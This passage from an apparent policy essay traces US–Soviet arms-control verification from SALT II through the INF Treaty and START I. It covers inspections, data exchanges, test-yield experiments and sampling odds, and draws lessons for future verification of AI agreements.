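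The calibration data required by the 1974 protocol would have let each side correct its seismic estimates, at least in part. But under the text in the Ford Library release, the parties would exchange those data only when they exchanged ratifications. American critics opposed ratification because the estimates were too uncertain, yet without ratification the United States had no right to the data that would have made them more certain. The data might not have won the critics over, since the United States would still have had to take the declared yields partly on trust. Even so, an AI agreement that delayed its first data exchange until legislatures had approved the whole agreement could stall in the same way.

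The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a missile defence, and the rule made the two distinguishable in photographs. In the early 1980s American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing inwards across Soviet territory. Dewey reports that it had gone unnoticed for about 18 months, because the United States concentrated its satellites on a few strategically important areas and did not know to look there. A radar takes years to build, so the United States still had time to object, but a hidden AI training run lasting a few months would be over before an 18-month delay ended.

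Once satellites had found the radar, nobody disputed its location. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. More photographs could not disprove a claim about its purpose, and the commission did not resolve the dispute. In 1989, after relations had changed, the Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

Encrypted telemetry was an even harder problem. American listeners could tell that Soviet missiles were encrypting data, but SALT II forbade this only where it impeded verification. To prove a violation, the United States would have had to say which signals it needed, which would have revealed something about what it could intercept. The missing data mattered in the dispute over the SS-25, a mobile missile that Washington called a second new type and therefore illegal. SALT II also capped the SS-18 at ten warheads,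 but by Dewey's account American analysts still did not know in 1987 whether it carried ten, fourteen or more. Dewey wanted to show that the Soviet Union cheated, and this uncertainty is poor evidence of that, but it does show the limits of satellite monitoring.

In 1986 President Reagan abandoned SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he cited the SS-25 missile, an excess of Soviet launchers and bombers, and Soviet encryption. His administration had already judged the verification terms of SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty ineffective and wanted inspectors on site.

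## 1980 to 1988: how inspection was accepted within two years

The Reagan administration made no progress on its demand for inspectors during its first years in office. The sharpest dispute was over the SS-20, a truck-launched Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded by bringing American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles to Europe. When the first arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That July he moved Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, to a largely ceremonial post and replaced him with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience.

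### An offer in January, instruments in July

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of 1999. He had sent Reagan the plan a day earlier, in a letter published by the National Security Archive (1986). The plan offered both remote observation and on-site inspection of weapons "destroyed or limited", and any further measures the two sides might need. In 1961 Zorin had offered control over the weapons a country scrapped but not over those it kept. Gorbachev's wording dropped that distinction, because a country keeps the weapons that are only limited.

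The offer depended on a ban on weapons in space, which meant giving up most of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield. Gorbachev also offered inspections under a nuclear test ban, but only for verification of the ban "and not of anything else". Many in Washington thought the plan was propaganda, and the Soviet officials involved still disagree about how serious it was. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan not to reject it, because it included steps the United States had itself proposed. Hotta (2021) found in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* that Soviet diplomacy did not change profoundly in the months after the announcement.

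On 26 April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. Gorbachev had begun to retreat from secrecy before the accident, offering inspection three months earlier. Hotta argues that Chernobyl was not the decisive push towards the agreement reached in Stockholm that September.

The first American monitors to work near a Soviet weapons test site were private citizens. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). In July American seismologists installed the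 first instruments at Karkaralinsk, near the Semipalatinsk site, and by the autumn they were recording at three places. They planned to put more sensitive seismometers at the bottom of 300-foot boreholes, where they could detect an explosion on the test site as small as a few tons. The project cost the NRDC an estimated $2.4 million in its first year.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. That suited Gorbachev's condition, since instruments beside an inactive test site confirm only that nobody is testing. The data could still help scientists judge how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which had been part of the argument over the 150-kiloton limit. But the main novelty was political, because Moscow was now letting Americans run the equipment, whereas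 in 1963 it had offered unmanned stations that foreigners could visit for maintenance.

The difficulty over access came from Washington. Soviet seismologists were due to visit Nevada in November to help choose sites for the matching stations. The Reagan administration would let them see the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the yield of large explosions. The administration wanted better yield measurement so that it could ratify the 1974 treaty. The project was meant to promote a complete ban, which the administration opposed. The Soviet side replied that these scientists were the wrong people for a CORRTEX demonstration, and the scientists did not see the sites. The NRDC credited its project with helping to win a House vote on 8 August to cut off funds for a year for all but the smallest tests. House and Senate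 negotiators dropped the measure in October.

### Stockholm: inspectors without data

The first agreement between governments concerned troops, not missiles. Thirty-five states from Europe and North America had been meeting in Stockholm since January 1984 to find ways of making a surprise attack in Europe less likely. NATO countries wanted advance notice of military exercises and a right to inspect them. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations, such as a pledge not to use force, and insisted on including naval activities. The Los Angeles Times (1986) traced the first real progress to Gorbachev's speech of 15 January, in which he agreed to postpone the naval question. Moscow then accepted a yearly calendar of exercises.

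On 19 August the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference that his government could agree to on-site inspections. At the end of the month Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, flew to Stockholm to confirm it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* described the visit as unusual. According to Hotta, Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky had pushed inspection through over opposition from the KGB and the military. Akhromeyev had helped to write the January plan, so the General Staff had not been against arms control as such, but it objected to admitting foreign officers.

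The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), dated 19 September, covered Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains. States had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to larger ones. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. The two governments could dispute the reasons for the request, but this could not delay the inspection. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars.

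The right to inspect was limited. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The host could keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, so they could count tanks in a field but not look into a barracks. The West wanted the teams to fly in aircraft from neutral countries, and the East insisted on the host's aircraft. Days before the talks ended, a newspaper reported that Washington was ready to concede the point. Robert Barry, the chief American delegate, told Congress that the leak had an immediate effect on the other side.

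According to Barry's testimony in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), Moscow still refused the West's request to exchange information on where forces were normally based and what they could do. It would not agree to name the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western countries had been doing since 1975. In this agreement, Moscow accepted foreign inspectors while refusing a basic exchange of data, the reverse of the order that the step-by-step model predicts. Perhaps an occasional visit by four people, whose route the hosts could watch, seemed less dangerous than a standing list of units.

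Barry expected this "first trial" of challenge inspection to help in designing checks for arms control treaties, a much harder job. But American officers carried out the first inspection of a Soviet exercise, near Minsk, only at the end of August 1987. Gorbachev had already offered extensive inspection of missiles by then, so he cannot have learned from the Stockholm visits that inspection was tolerable. The agreement could still have helped, because Gorbachev's side had already won the argument with the General Staff once.

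### Reykjavik and the separate missile deal

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Akhromeyev led the Soviet experts in the arms talks held alongside the leaders' meetings, opposite the American negotiator Paul Nitze. The two sides agreed that each could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle. The summit then collapsed because Gorbachev had tied the missile cuts to limits on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, and Reagan would not accept the limits.

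Verification had therefore stopped being the main obstacle by October 1986, but the two sides still had no treaty. On 26 February 1987 the Soviet leadership decided to "untie the package" and seek a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles, and it announced the decision two days later. In a memorandum to Gorbachev published by the National Security Archive (2019), his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office.

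The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March and proposed inspections at "any time and place". To the Americans' surprise, the Soviet Union accepted the principle. When Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered more than the Americans were prepared for. He also agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile, although the Soviet side said its range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 of them, which many Soviet officers resented.

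### Why zero was easier to check than 100

Satellites could count silos, but an SS-20 launcher was a vehicle that could leave its base for the forest. Each launcher could also have spare missiles, which were even easier to hide. The same was true of the American weapons, which also travelled on trucks. Satellites might find most of the bases, but they could not show how many missiles each side had built.

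The ceiling agreed at Reykjavik would have made verification harder. With three warheads on each missile, a limit of 100 warheads allowed 33 SS-20s, which would still have needed bases, crews, spare parts and test flights. An American analyst who spotted one on a road could not have told whether it was one of the 33 or an illegal 34th without knowing where the others were. To police the limit, Washington wanted inspectors stationed at missile plants to track the weapons from the factory to the units that used them.

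In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads and accepted a worldwide ban, which also covered shorter-range missiles. After the deadline for destruction, a single SS-20 anywhere would be a violation, so nobody would need to count the rest. The supporting bases and training units would have to go too, leaving fewer places where a forbidden missile could go unnoticed. A ban on test flights would also make hidden missiles less reliable every year. Terry Shroeder, a State Department official, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that it is easier to detect cheating "if there are no missiles around". A ban does not help to find a missile that never leaves its hiding place, but it makes hiding one less useful.

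The ban was easy to check elsewhere, but the plant at Votkinsk needed permanent monitoring. It had made the SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a slightly larger long-range missile that also travelled on a truck. Washington had accused Moscow of breaking SALT II with the SS-25. Because the new treaty did not cover long-range missiles, Votkinsk would stay open. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains the American worry that a banned SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25.

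The negotiators also arranged for satellites to help monitor the SS-25. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the launchers for a satellite to photograph. This arrangement lasted for three years or until a treaty on long-range missiles came into force. It required more of the host than SALT II had, since Soviet crews had to display their weapons when asked.

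### Washington narrows its request

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, American officials in 1987 were considering inspections at two hours' notice of any facility that might be making the banned weapons, and six resident teams of 100 people each on the other side's territory. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States and at bases in Western Europe. American officials did not have to think hard about admitting them as long as Moscow was certain to refuse.

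In August the United States gave the Soviet delegation in Geneva a smaller plan. It allowed far fewer inspections and dropped the resident teams at factories, but kept surprise visits to places where one side suspected illegal activity. A State Department spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, denied that this was a retreat and said that a total ban needed less checking. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that the revision removed provisions Moscow could have used to spy on Western facilities unrelated to the treaty. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that Soviet inspectors would collect American technology. The European countries that housed the missiles had doubts about inspections on their soil, and some Senate Democrats reportedly thought the plans too intrusive. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov, quoted in Time, welcomed the smaller plan.

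Both explanations are partly true. The ban explains why Washington thought it could do without resident monitors, since it expected the factories that made the missiles to close. It does not explain the loss of access to suspect sites. A country that cheated would hide forbidden missiles at an undeclared site whether the limit was 100 or zero, and under a ban those sites were almost the only ones left to worry about. Yet the final treaty let inspectors visit only sites that the owner had listed. Fear of what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States better explains that restriction.

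The American proposal of March 1987 resembles the offers that Krass called onus-shifting, at least in its effect. Washington found out what it was willing to open to inspection only when Moscow agreed. In the last stage of the talks, Moscow wanted more intrusion than Washington did on some of the provisions still in dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to ‘Tilt’ to Stiff Verification*. The provision for resident monitors returned because Votkinsk was staying open. The two sides settled inspections at production plants only in the final minutes of the talks on 24 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

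### What the INF Treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave each side three years to destroy them. Each side could remove the warheads first and keep the nuclear material.

An agreed memorandum listed the missiles and launchers and, unlike the SALT II figures, gave their locations. It also included technical descriptions so that inspectors could recognise each type. The two governments had to update the list and notify each other when they moved missiles or were about to destroy them. The first round of inspections was meant to check the list.

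| Type of inspection | Purpose | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers at the listed sites | Once, within 60 days from 1 July 1988 |
| Elimination | Confirm the destruction of missiles and launchers | As destruction went on, until mid-1991 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity | Once for each site, after it closed |
| Short notice | Look for banned missiles at listed sites, including closed ones | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
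| Continuous monitoring | Watch what left one plant in each country | Every day, for 3 to 13 years |

The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 inspections over 13 years. Inspectors could return to a base after it had closed, which mattered because missiles could easily be put back there. Each type of visit covered a different stage in a missile's life, and monitoring covered new production. The Stockholm Document, by comparison, obliged the Soviet Union to accept no more than three inspections a year from all other states combined. In the treaty's first full year, the two sides had the right to conduct more than 340, according to the official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

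Both sides had the same obligations, but the Soviet Union had to open more sites and destroy more missiles. It opened 130 sites on its own territory and in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The United States opened 31, at home and in five Western European countries, all of which had to consent. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), and the United States destroyed 846 (677 and 169). Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

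Each side could keep up to 30 resident monitors at one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The INF Treaty allowed this until 2001, and START I extended the American stay at Votkinsk to 21 years. Both governments used their own inspectors rather than an international body's. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that bilateral treaties in a database of 33 arms control agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time.

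### Five months to build an inspectorate

When the leaders signed the treaty, the United States had no organisation that could carry it out. Officials estimated that inspecting Soviet sites and escorting Soviet inspectors around American ones would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create an On-Site Inspection Agency, and the department established it 11 days later. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been a military attaché in Moscow, became director on 1 February. About 40 staff joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington.

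Lajoie had five months before the first inspections. He met the deadline largely because the armed forces already employed the people he needed, including Russian linguists, former attachés and officers who had served in Pershing II and cruise missile units. An AI inspectorate might not have such a pool. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

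The two sides also disagreed over how to apply the inspection terms they had signed. In May 1988 the Senate postponed its debate on ratification because some senators thought Moscow was backsliding and leaving loopholes for cheating. The Los Angeles Times' *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told* reported that Shultz and Shevardnadze settled the disputed points in two days. Shultz said such differences came from putting an unprecedented system into practice.

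The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and baseline inspections began on 1 July, about 22 months after Akhromeyev's announcement in Stockholm. Inspectors had two months to cover 161 sites. The agency later reported, on a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, that it had made 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams since that July. Two of its former directors wrote in Defense One (2020) that inspections once dismissed as impossible became routine.

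## 1988 to 1994: trial runs and the full system for long-range missiles

In August 1988, the second month of INF inspections, Soviet scientists installed instruments in the Nevada desert to measure an American nuclear explosion. No treaty gave them the right to do so. The two governments had arranged the visit as an experiment, to see how a method worked before promising to accept it. They agreed on further trials over the next year, and private scientists organised one of their own. In 1991 the governments signed START I, which combined remote observation, data exchange, notification, inspection and continuous monitoring in one system for long-range missiles.

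### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in 1974, but by 1988 neither had ratified it. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion's yield. American officials had mostly estimated Soviet yields from seismometers outside the Soviet Union, but they now preferred a method called CORRTEX, which required American staff and equipment at the Soviet test site. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the talks in Geneva. According to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between the laboratories, the two sides decided to compare the two methods on real explosions. The White House dated this agreement to the Washington summit of December 1987 (Reagan Library, 1988). Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the terms in Moscow the following May.

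Each country set off one device at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and both teams measured each explosion on site. CORRTEX, a hydrodynamic method, tracks the shock wave close to the explosion, where the rock still behaves like a fluid. The team lowers a cable into a hole beside the charge and calculates the yield from how fast the shock front crushes and shortens the cable. Seismometers record the weaker motion that reaches distant stations, and that motion varies with the local rock.

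Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves alone, very close to the figures from the site. They used calibration curves that predated the test, and thought the comparison supported earlier conclusions about the size of Soviet tests and Soviet compliance. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, got 118 kilotons from four stations, the farthest about 740 kilometres away.

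Their margin of error also gave the other side of the argument some support. At 95 per cent confidence the seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.62 either way, so the explosion could have been between about 70 and 183 kilotons. A single estimate therefore could not rule out a test above the 150-kiloton limit. Over dozens of tests the random errors would largely cancel, and monitors would detect a government that regularly exceeded the limit. Errors caused by the local rock would not cancel, however, and one measured explosion could correct for them only where the rock was similar.

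On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive, and that Moscow should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library). In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) that allowed Washington's method, measuring the shock wave at the site, but only for tests planned above 50 kilotons. For those tests, the side not hosting the test could use this method, designated seismic stations, or both. Above 35 kilotons it could send inspectors to check the test conditions, but above 50 it had to choose between this inspection and the shock-wave measurement.

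If a host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure its two largest tests that year, so the host could not avoid measurement by testing only smaller devices. The protocol's stated reasons for this guarantee are to build confidence in the new arrangements and to improve each side's remote observation. Yields measured at the site calibrate the seismic estimates that each side makes from abroad. In the step-by-step model, remote observation is the foundation for on-site access, but here access made remote observation more accurate.

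The experiment also got around the 1974 rule that calibration data had to wait for ratification, because a one-off experiment did not need to be ratified. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification in 1990. That is plausible, although the Reagan administration had made better yield measurement a condition for ratification, so the experiment mostly met an American objection.

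Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled that working step by step had built confidence and trust. These accounts are some of the most direct testimony for the step-by-step model, but they come from participants who were proud of their role. They show that the scientists came to trust each other, not that the officials who decided about missile bases did.

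### Wyoming: practising before the treaty

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met the new American secretary of state at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Negotiators had not finished START, but the two governments signed an *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989), which allowed them to try out parts of the verification system before the treaty was complete, while mistakes had no legal consequences. They also agreed to notify each other in advance of major strategic exercises.

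On 23 September, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate memorandum that used the same approach for chemical weapons. Many countries were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban. An American fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), describes a two-phase experiment and data exchange that Washington had wanted since 1984 and that was meant to make the convention easier to negotiate, ratify and carry out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the memorandum provided for exchange visits, data on chemical weapons and a limited number of challenge inspections. It therefore combined data exchange with inspection years before the convention.

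FAS also reports that the On-Site Inspection Agency gained valuable experience from the memorandum. The memorandum's effect on treaty texts is harder to show, and no clause of START I can be traced to Wyoming as directly as the 1990 protocol can be traced to the two explosions. Ifft, who served on the START delegation, says only that experience in the START and test-ban talks showed the value of reciprocal visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention did include challenge inspections, which the agency's inspectors had practised, but by 2014 no member had ever asked for one.

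### The warhead on the *Slava*

The START negotiators were also stuck over sea-launched cruise missiles, small long-range weapons that ships and submarines can carry with either nuclear or conventional warheads. Moscow argued that limits on other long-range weapons could become meaningless if these missiles stayed unrestricted (Fetter and von Hippel 1990, *The Black Sea Experiment*). Washington was ahead in both nuclear and conventional versions and felt no urgency. It said that nobody could verify a limit on missiles so easy to make and store unnoticed. The US Navy did not want Soviet officials on its ships, and its policy was never to confirm or deny that a ship carried nuclear warheads, because many foreign ports objected to them.

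At the December 1987 summit the two sides had agreed to conduct experiments on this problem, but none had followed. Thomas Cochran arranged one with Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev. Cochran was a scientist at the NRDC, which had already set up the seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) describes a disagreement among Soviet scientists that may have interested Velikhov. One of them claimed that detectors could find a warhead from kilometres away, while a joint American–Soviet study estimated tens of metres. Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strongly to providing a warhead, but by Cochran's account Gorbachev ordered it anyway.

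On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, American physicists placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a nuclear cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise instrument so close to one of its warheads before. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. By adding time for set-up and calibration, the Americans collected about 24 minutes of data. The readings showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials of a nuclear weapon. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors detected the warhead from up to 76 metres away. A large detector on a ship alongside could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from that of the cruiser's steel.

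The conditions were easy because the launcher stood above the deck and had no shielding. Scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that these techniques would have extreme difficulty detecting a warhead that was shielded, stored near a ship's reactor, or made without certain isotopes. The experiment showed that inspectors could find a warhead in a known launcher, but it did not resolve Washington's main objection, which was about missiles in unknown locations.

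The test also raised the question of how much such measurements reveal about a weapon's design. Fetter and von Hippel found that the gamma readings revealed no sensitive design information, and Cochran's team thought this would hold for measurements taken at a few points for less than an hour. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California then compared the readings with a library of American warhead designs, and Cochran heard that they had worked out the general type of the Soviet weapon. He thought this was harmless, but a weapons designer might not. The harm depends on how much the other side already knows, which an inspected country cannot judge.

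START I did not include such a detector check for cruise missiles at sea. Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships. Powell replied in December 1989 that no effective verification regime had been found, and that reloading the ships in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove the weapons unilaterally, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge the following week. Both sides carried out most of these pledges over about two years, without a treaty or any joint verification. Cochran believes that public demonstrations influence policymakers more than reports do, but he organised this one, and the outcome suggests that the lack of a detector had not been the obstacle.

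Ifft explains that INF and START inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared not to be a nuclear weapon really wasn't one. A limit on warheads themselves would require proof that an object is a real warhead and not just a piece of radioactive material, which is harder and takes more revealing measurements. One solution under study is an "information barrier", a sealed device that makes the measurement, stores nothing and shows only a red or green light.

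### One missile under START I

START I, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages, and Mayhew and colleagues call the whole system by far the most detailed until then. The INF negotiators had avoided the problem of counting by banning all the missiles the treaty covered. START I left thousands of weapons legal, so each side had to be able to tell a permitted missile from an extra one.

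When an SS-25 leaves the Votkinsk plant on its truck, it passes American monitors at the gate. It carries a unique identifier, a string of letters and digits that inspectors can read and record. Moscow notifies Washington that the missile is moving to a base. In the exchanged data, the base's count then rises, say from 26 missiles to 27, and the count for the place it left falls by one. American satellite photographs show how many shelters and launchers the base has.

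Later an inspection team arrives at short notice. It already has a list of what should be at the base, so it can compare the number of missiles it finds with the declared number and their identifiers with earlier records. It can also choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. If the missile goes out on an exercise, Moscow has to announce that too. The announcement would explain a satellite photograph of an SS-25 on a forest road. The same photograph would have had no such explanation under the 100-warhead limit that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik.

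Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. The owner could lie in the data exchange, but the lie would have to match the gate records, the notifications, the photographs and whatever inspectors might find on a visit. If Moscow tried to hide a 28th missile at the base, an inspector would notice if it had no identifier, and inspectors might find the same number at two bases if the identifier was copied. To keep the missile away from inspectors, Moscow would have to keep it, its crew and its maintenance away from the base.

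Inspectors checked the first declarations and later updates, counted warheads, confirmed that weapons had been destroyed or converted, and returned to closed sites. Each side also had to show new or modified weapons at one-time exhibitions, which could give more access than a regular inspection. By Ifft's count, the two sides carried out more than 1,100 inspections under START I. The treaty also allowed challenge inspections, but neither side needed them.

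Some of START I's safeguards did not depend on site visits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty banned the encryption of telemetry outright, which removed the SALT II dispute over which signals each side needed. The treaty also limited one route to breakout by limiting each government to 1,250 warheads that it could take off its missiles and stop counting. In practice, serial numbers proved so useful that New START extended them to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

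### Why the list has to come first

Part of the usual order is logically necessary. An inspector who counts 27 missiles at a base cannot judge compliance unless the host has declared how many should be there. That declaration in turn depends on definitions. START I had 124, and according to Ifft, defining a missile was harder than many people had expected. The negotiators solved this by dividing all missiles into three classes, based on how their owners maintained, stored and transported them, and writing a different definition for each.

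Inspectors need an inventory of weapons only when they are checking how many there are. At a nuclear test, they compare the yield with a legal limit, so they need no inventory. After both sides had destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, inspectors had no permitted number to check, but they still needed a list of sites to know where to go.

Logic also does not determine how long the interval between data exchange and inspection should be. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their INF lists when they signed the treaty, and inspectors were checking them within seven months. START I provided for data and inspections in the same document. Inspectors must wait until the other side has drawn up a list, but that does not explain why two countries should spend ten years exchanging lists before they let anyone check them.

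### What ten visits can catch

Once there is a list, the chance of catching a cheat by visiting sites at random is easy to calculate. Let a country declare N sites, k of which are in violation, and let inspectors visit n of them. C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n sites from N. Of these, C(N−k, n) miss every site in violation. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

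Suppose three of 35 declared sites are in violation and inspectors make ten visits a year, the number that New START later allowed to sites with deployed weapons. If they choose the ten sites at random, the chance that all three violations are among the 25 sites they skip is (25 × 24 × 23) / (35 × 34 × 33), or about 35 per cent. They therefore have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation that year. If the violations continue and the inspectors draw a fresh random sample the next year, their chance of finding at least one over the two years is 1 − (0.35 × 0.35), or 88 per cent.

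| Sites in violation, out of 35 | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 49% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 88% |
| 5 | 84% | 97% |

Random visits are much more likely to catch widespread cheating than cheating at a single site. That suits a treaty whose parties mainly worry about large violations, provided that a cheating party cannot put all its extra missiles in one place. As with the unexplained tremors in the test-ban talks, inspectors who picked the most suspicious sites would do better than the table shows.

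The chances in the table are also too high because they rest on other assumptions. One is that anyone who visits a site in violation will recognise the problem. If an inspector had only an even chance of noticing, the 65 per cent would fall to 37. Another is that the host cannot hide the violation before inspectors arrive, which is why START I kept the notice short. A third is that the violation lasts. If inspectors spread their ten visits over the year, a three-month violation would overlap with two or three of them, and the chance of finding any of the three sites would be between 17 and 24 per cent. A hidden AI training run would not last for years, as a violation involving extra missiles usually does.

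The most serious limitation is that the formula covers only declared sites. If the illegal missiles are at a 36th site that is not on the list, inspectors would not find them even by visiting all 35 declared sites. Ifft counts the search for undeclared items among the most difficult tasks in verification, and in his examples it has often depended on events outside the inspection system. Inspectors uncovered most of Iraq's illegal weapons work only after the 1991 Gulf War gave them access. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Other countries learned that the Soviet Union was illegally producing anthrax because some of it leaked and killed people nearby.

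START I reduced this problem without removing it. Monitors at the Votkinsk gate made it hard to divert missiles from a known factory, and a missile from a secret factory would not have matched the records if it appeared at a declared base. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. That is a good record, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

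### Forty months between signature and force

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. The INF Treaty had taken less than six months from signing to entry into force. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and left long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, so START I now needed the agreement of five countries instead of two. For more than three years neither side could use its new inspection rights, though the United States still had its satellites and, under the INF Treaty, its monitors at Votkinsk.

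The negotiators had prepared for some delay before the treaty took effect, though surely not for the one that occurred. On the day of signature, the two governments also made three side agreements on work to be done in the meantime. They would hold the first exhibitions of weapons early, exchange the coordinates and diagrams of their sites, and give each other the names of their proposed inspectors, monitors and aircrew. The lists of names were due at least 30 days before the treaty took effect, so that each side had time to object to people it did not want to admit.

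## Why inspection deepened, and why it ended by 2026

When START I took effect in December 1994, the United States and Russia could send inspectors to each other's missile bases under two treaties. In 1972 they had agreed only to let each other watch from space. The step-by-step model attributes this change to experience. But the two governments later gave up most of these measures, when they had more experience of inspection than ever. A good explanation should account for both the growth of inspection and its decline.

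### What the weaker systems left behind

The IAEA best supports Baker's case for the model. It began work about a decade before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Its first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and during the 1960s it extended them to all the nuclear facilities that a state declared. From the early 1970s, NPT members without nuclear weapons signed comprehensive agreements that required them to account for their nuclear material. Inspectors measured the stocks often enough to notice a theft before anyone could finish a bomb. But the agreements gave inspectors very little power to look for undeclared plants.

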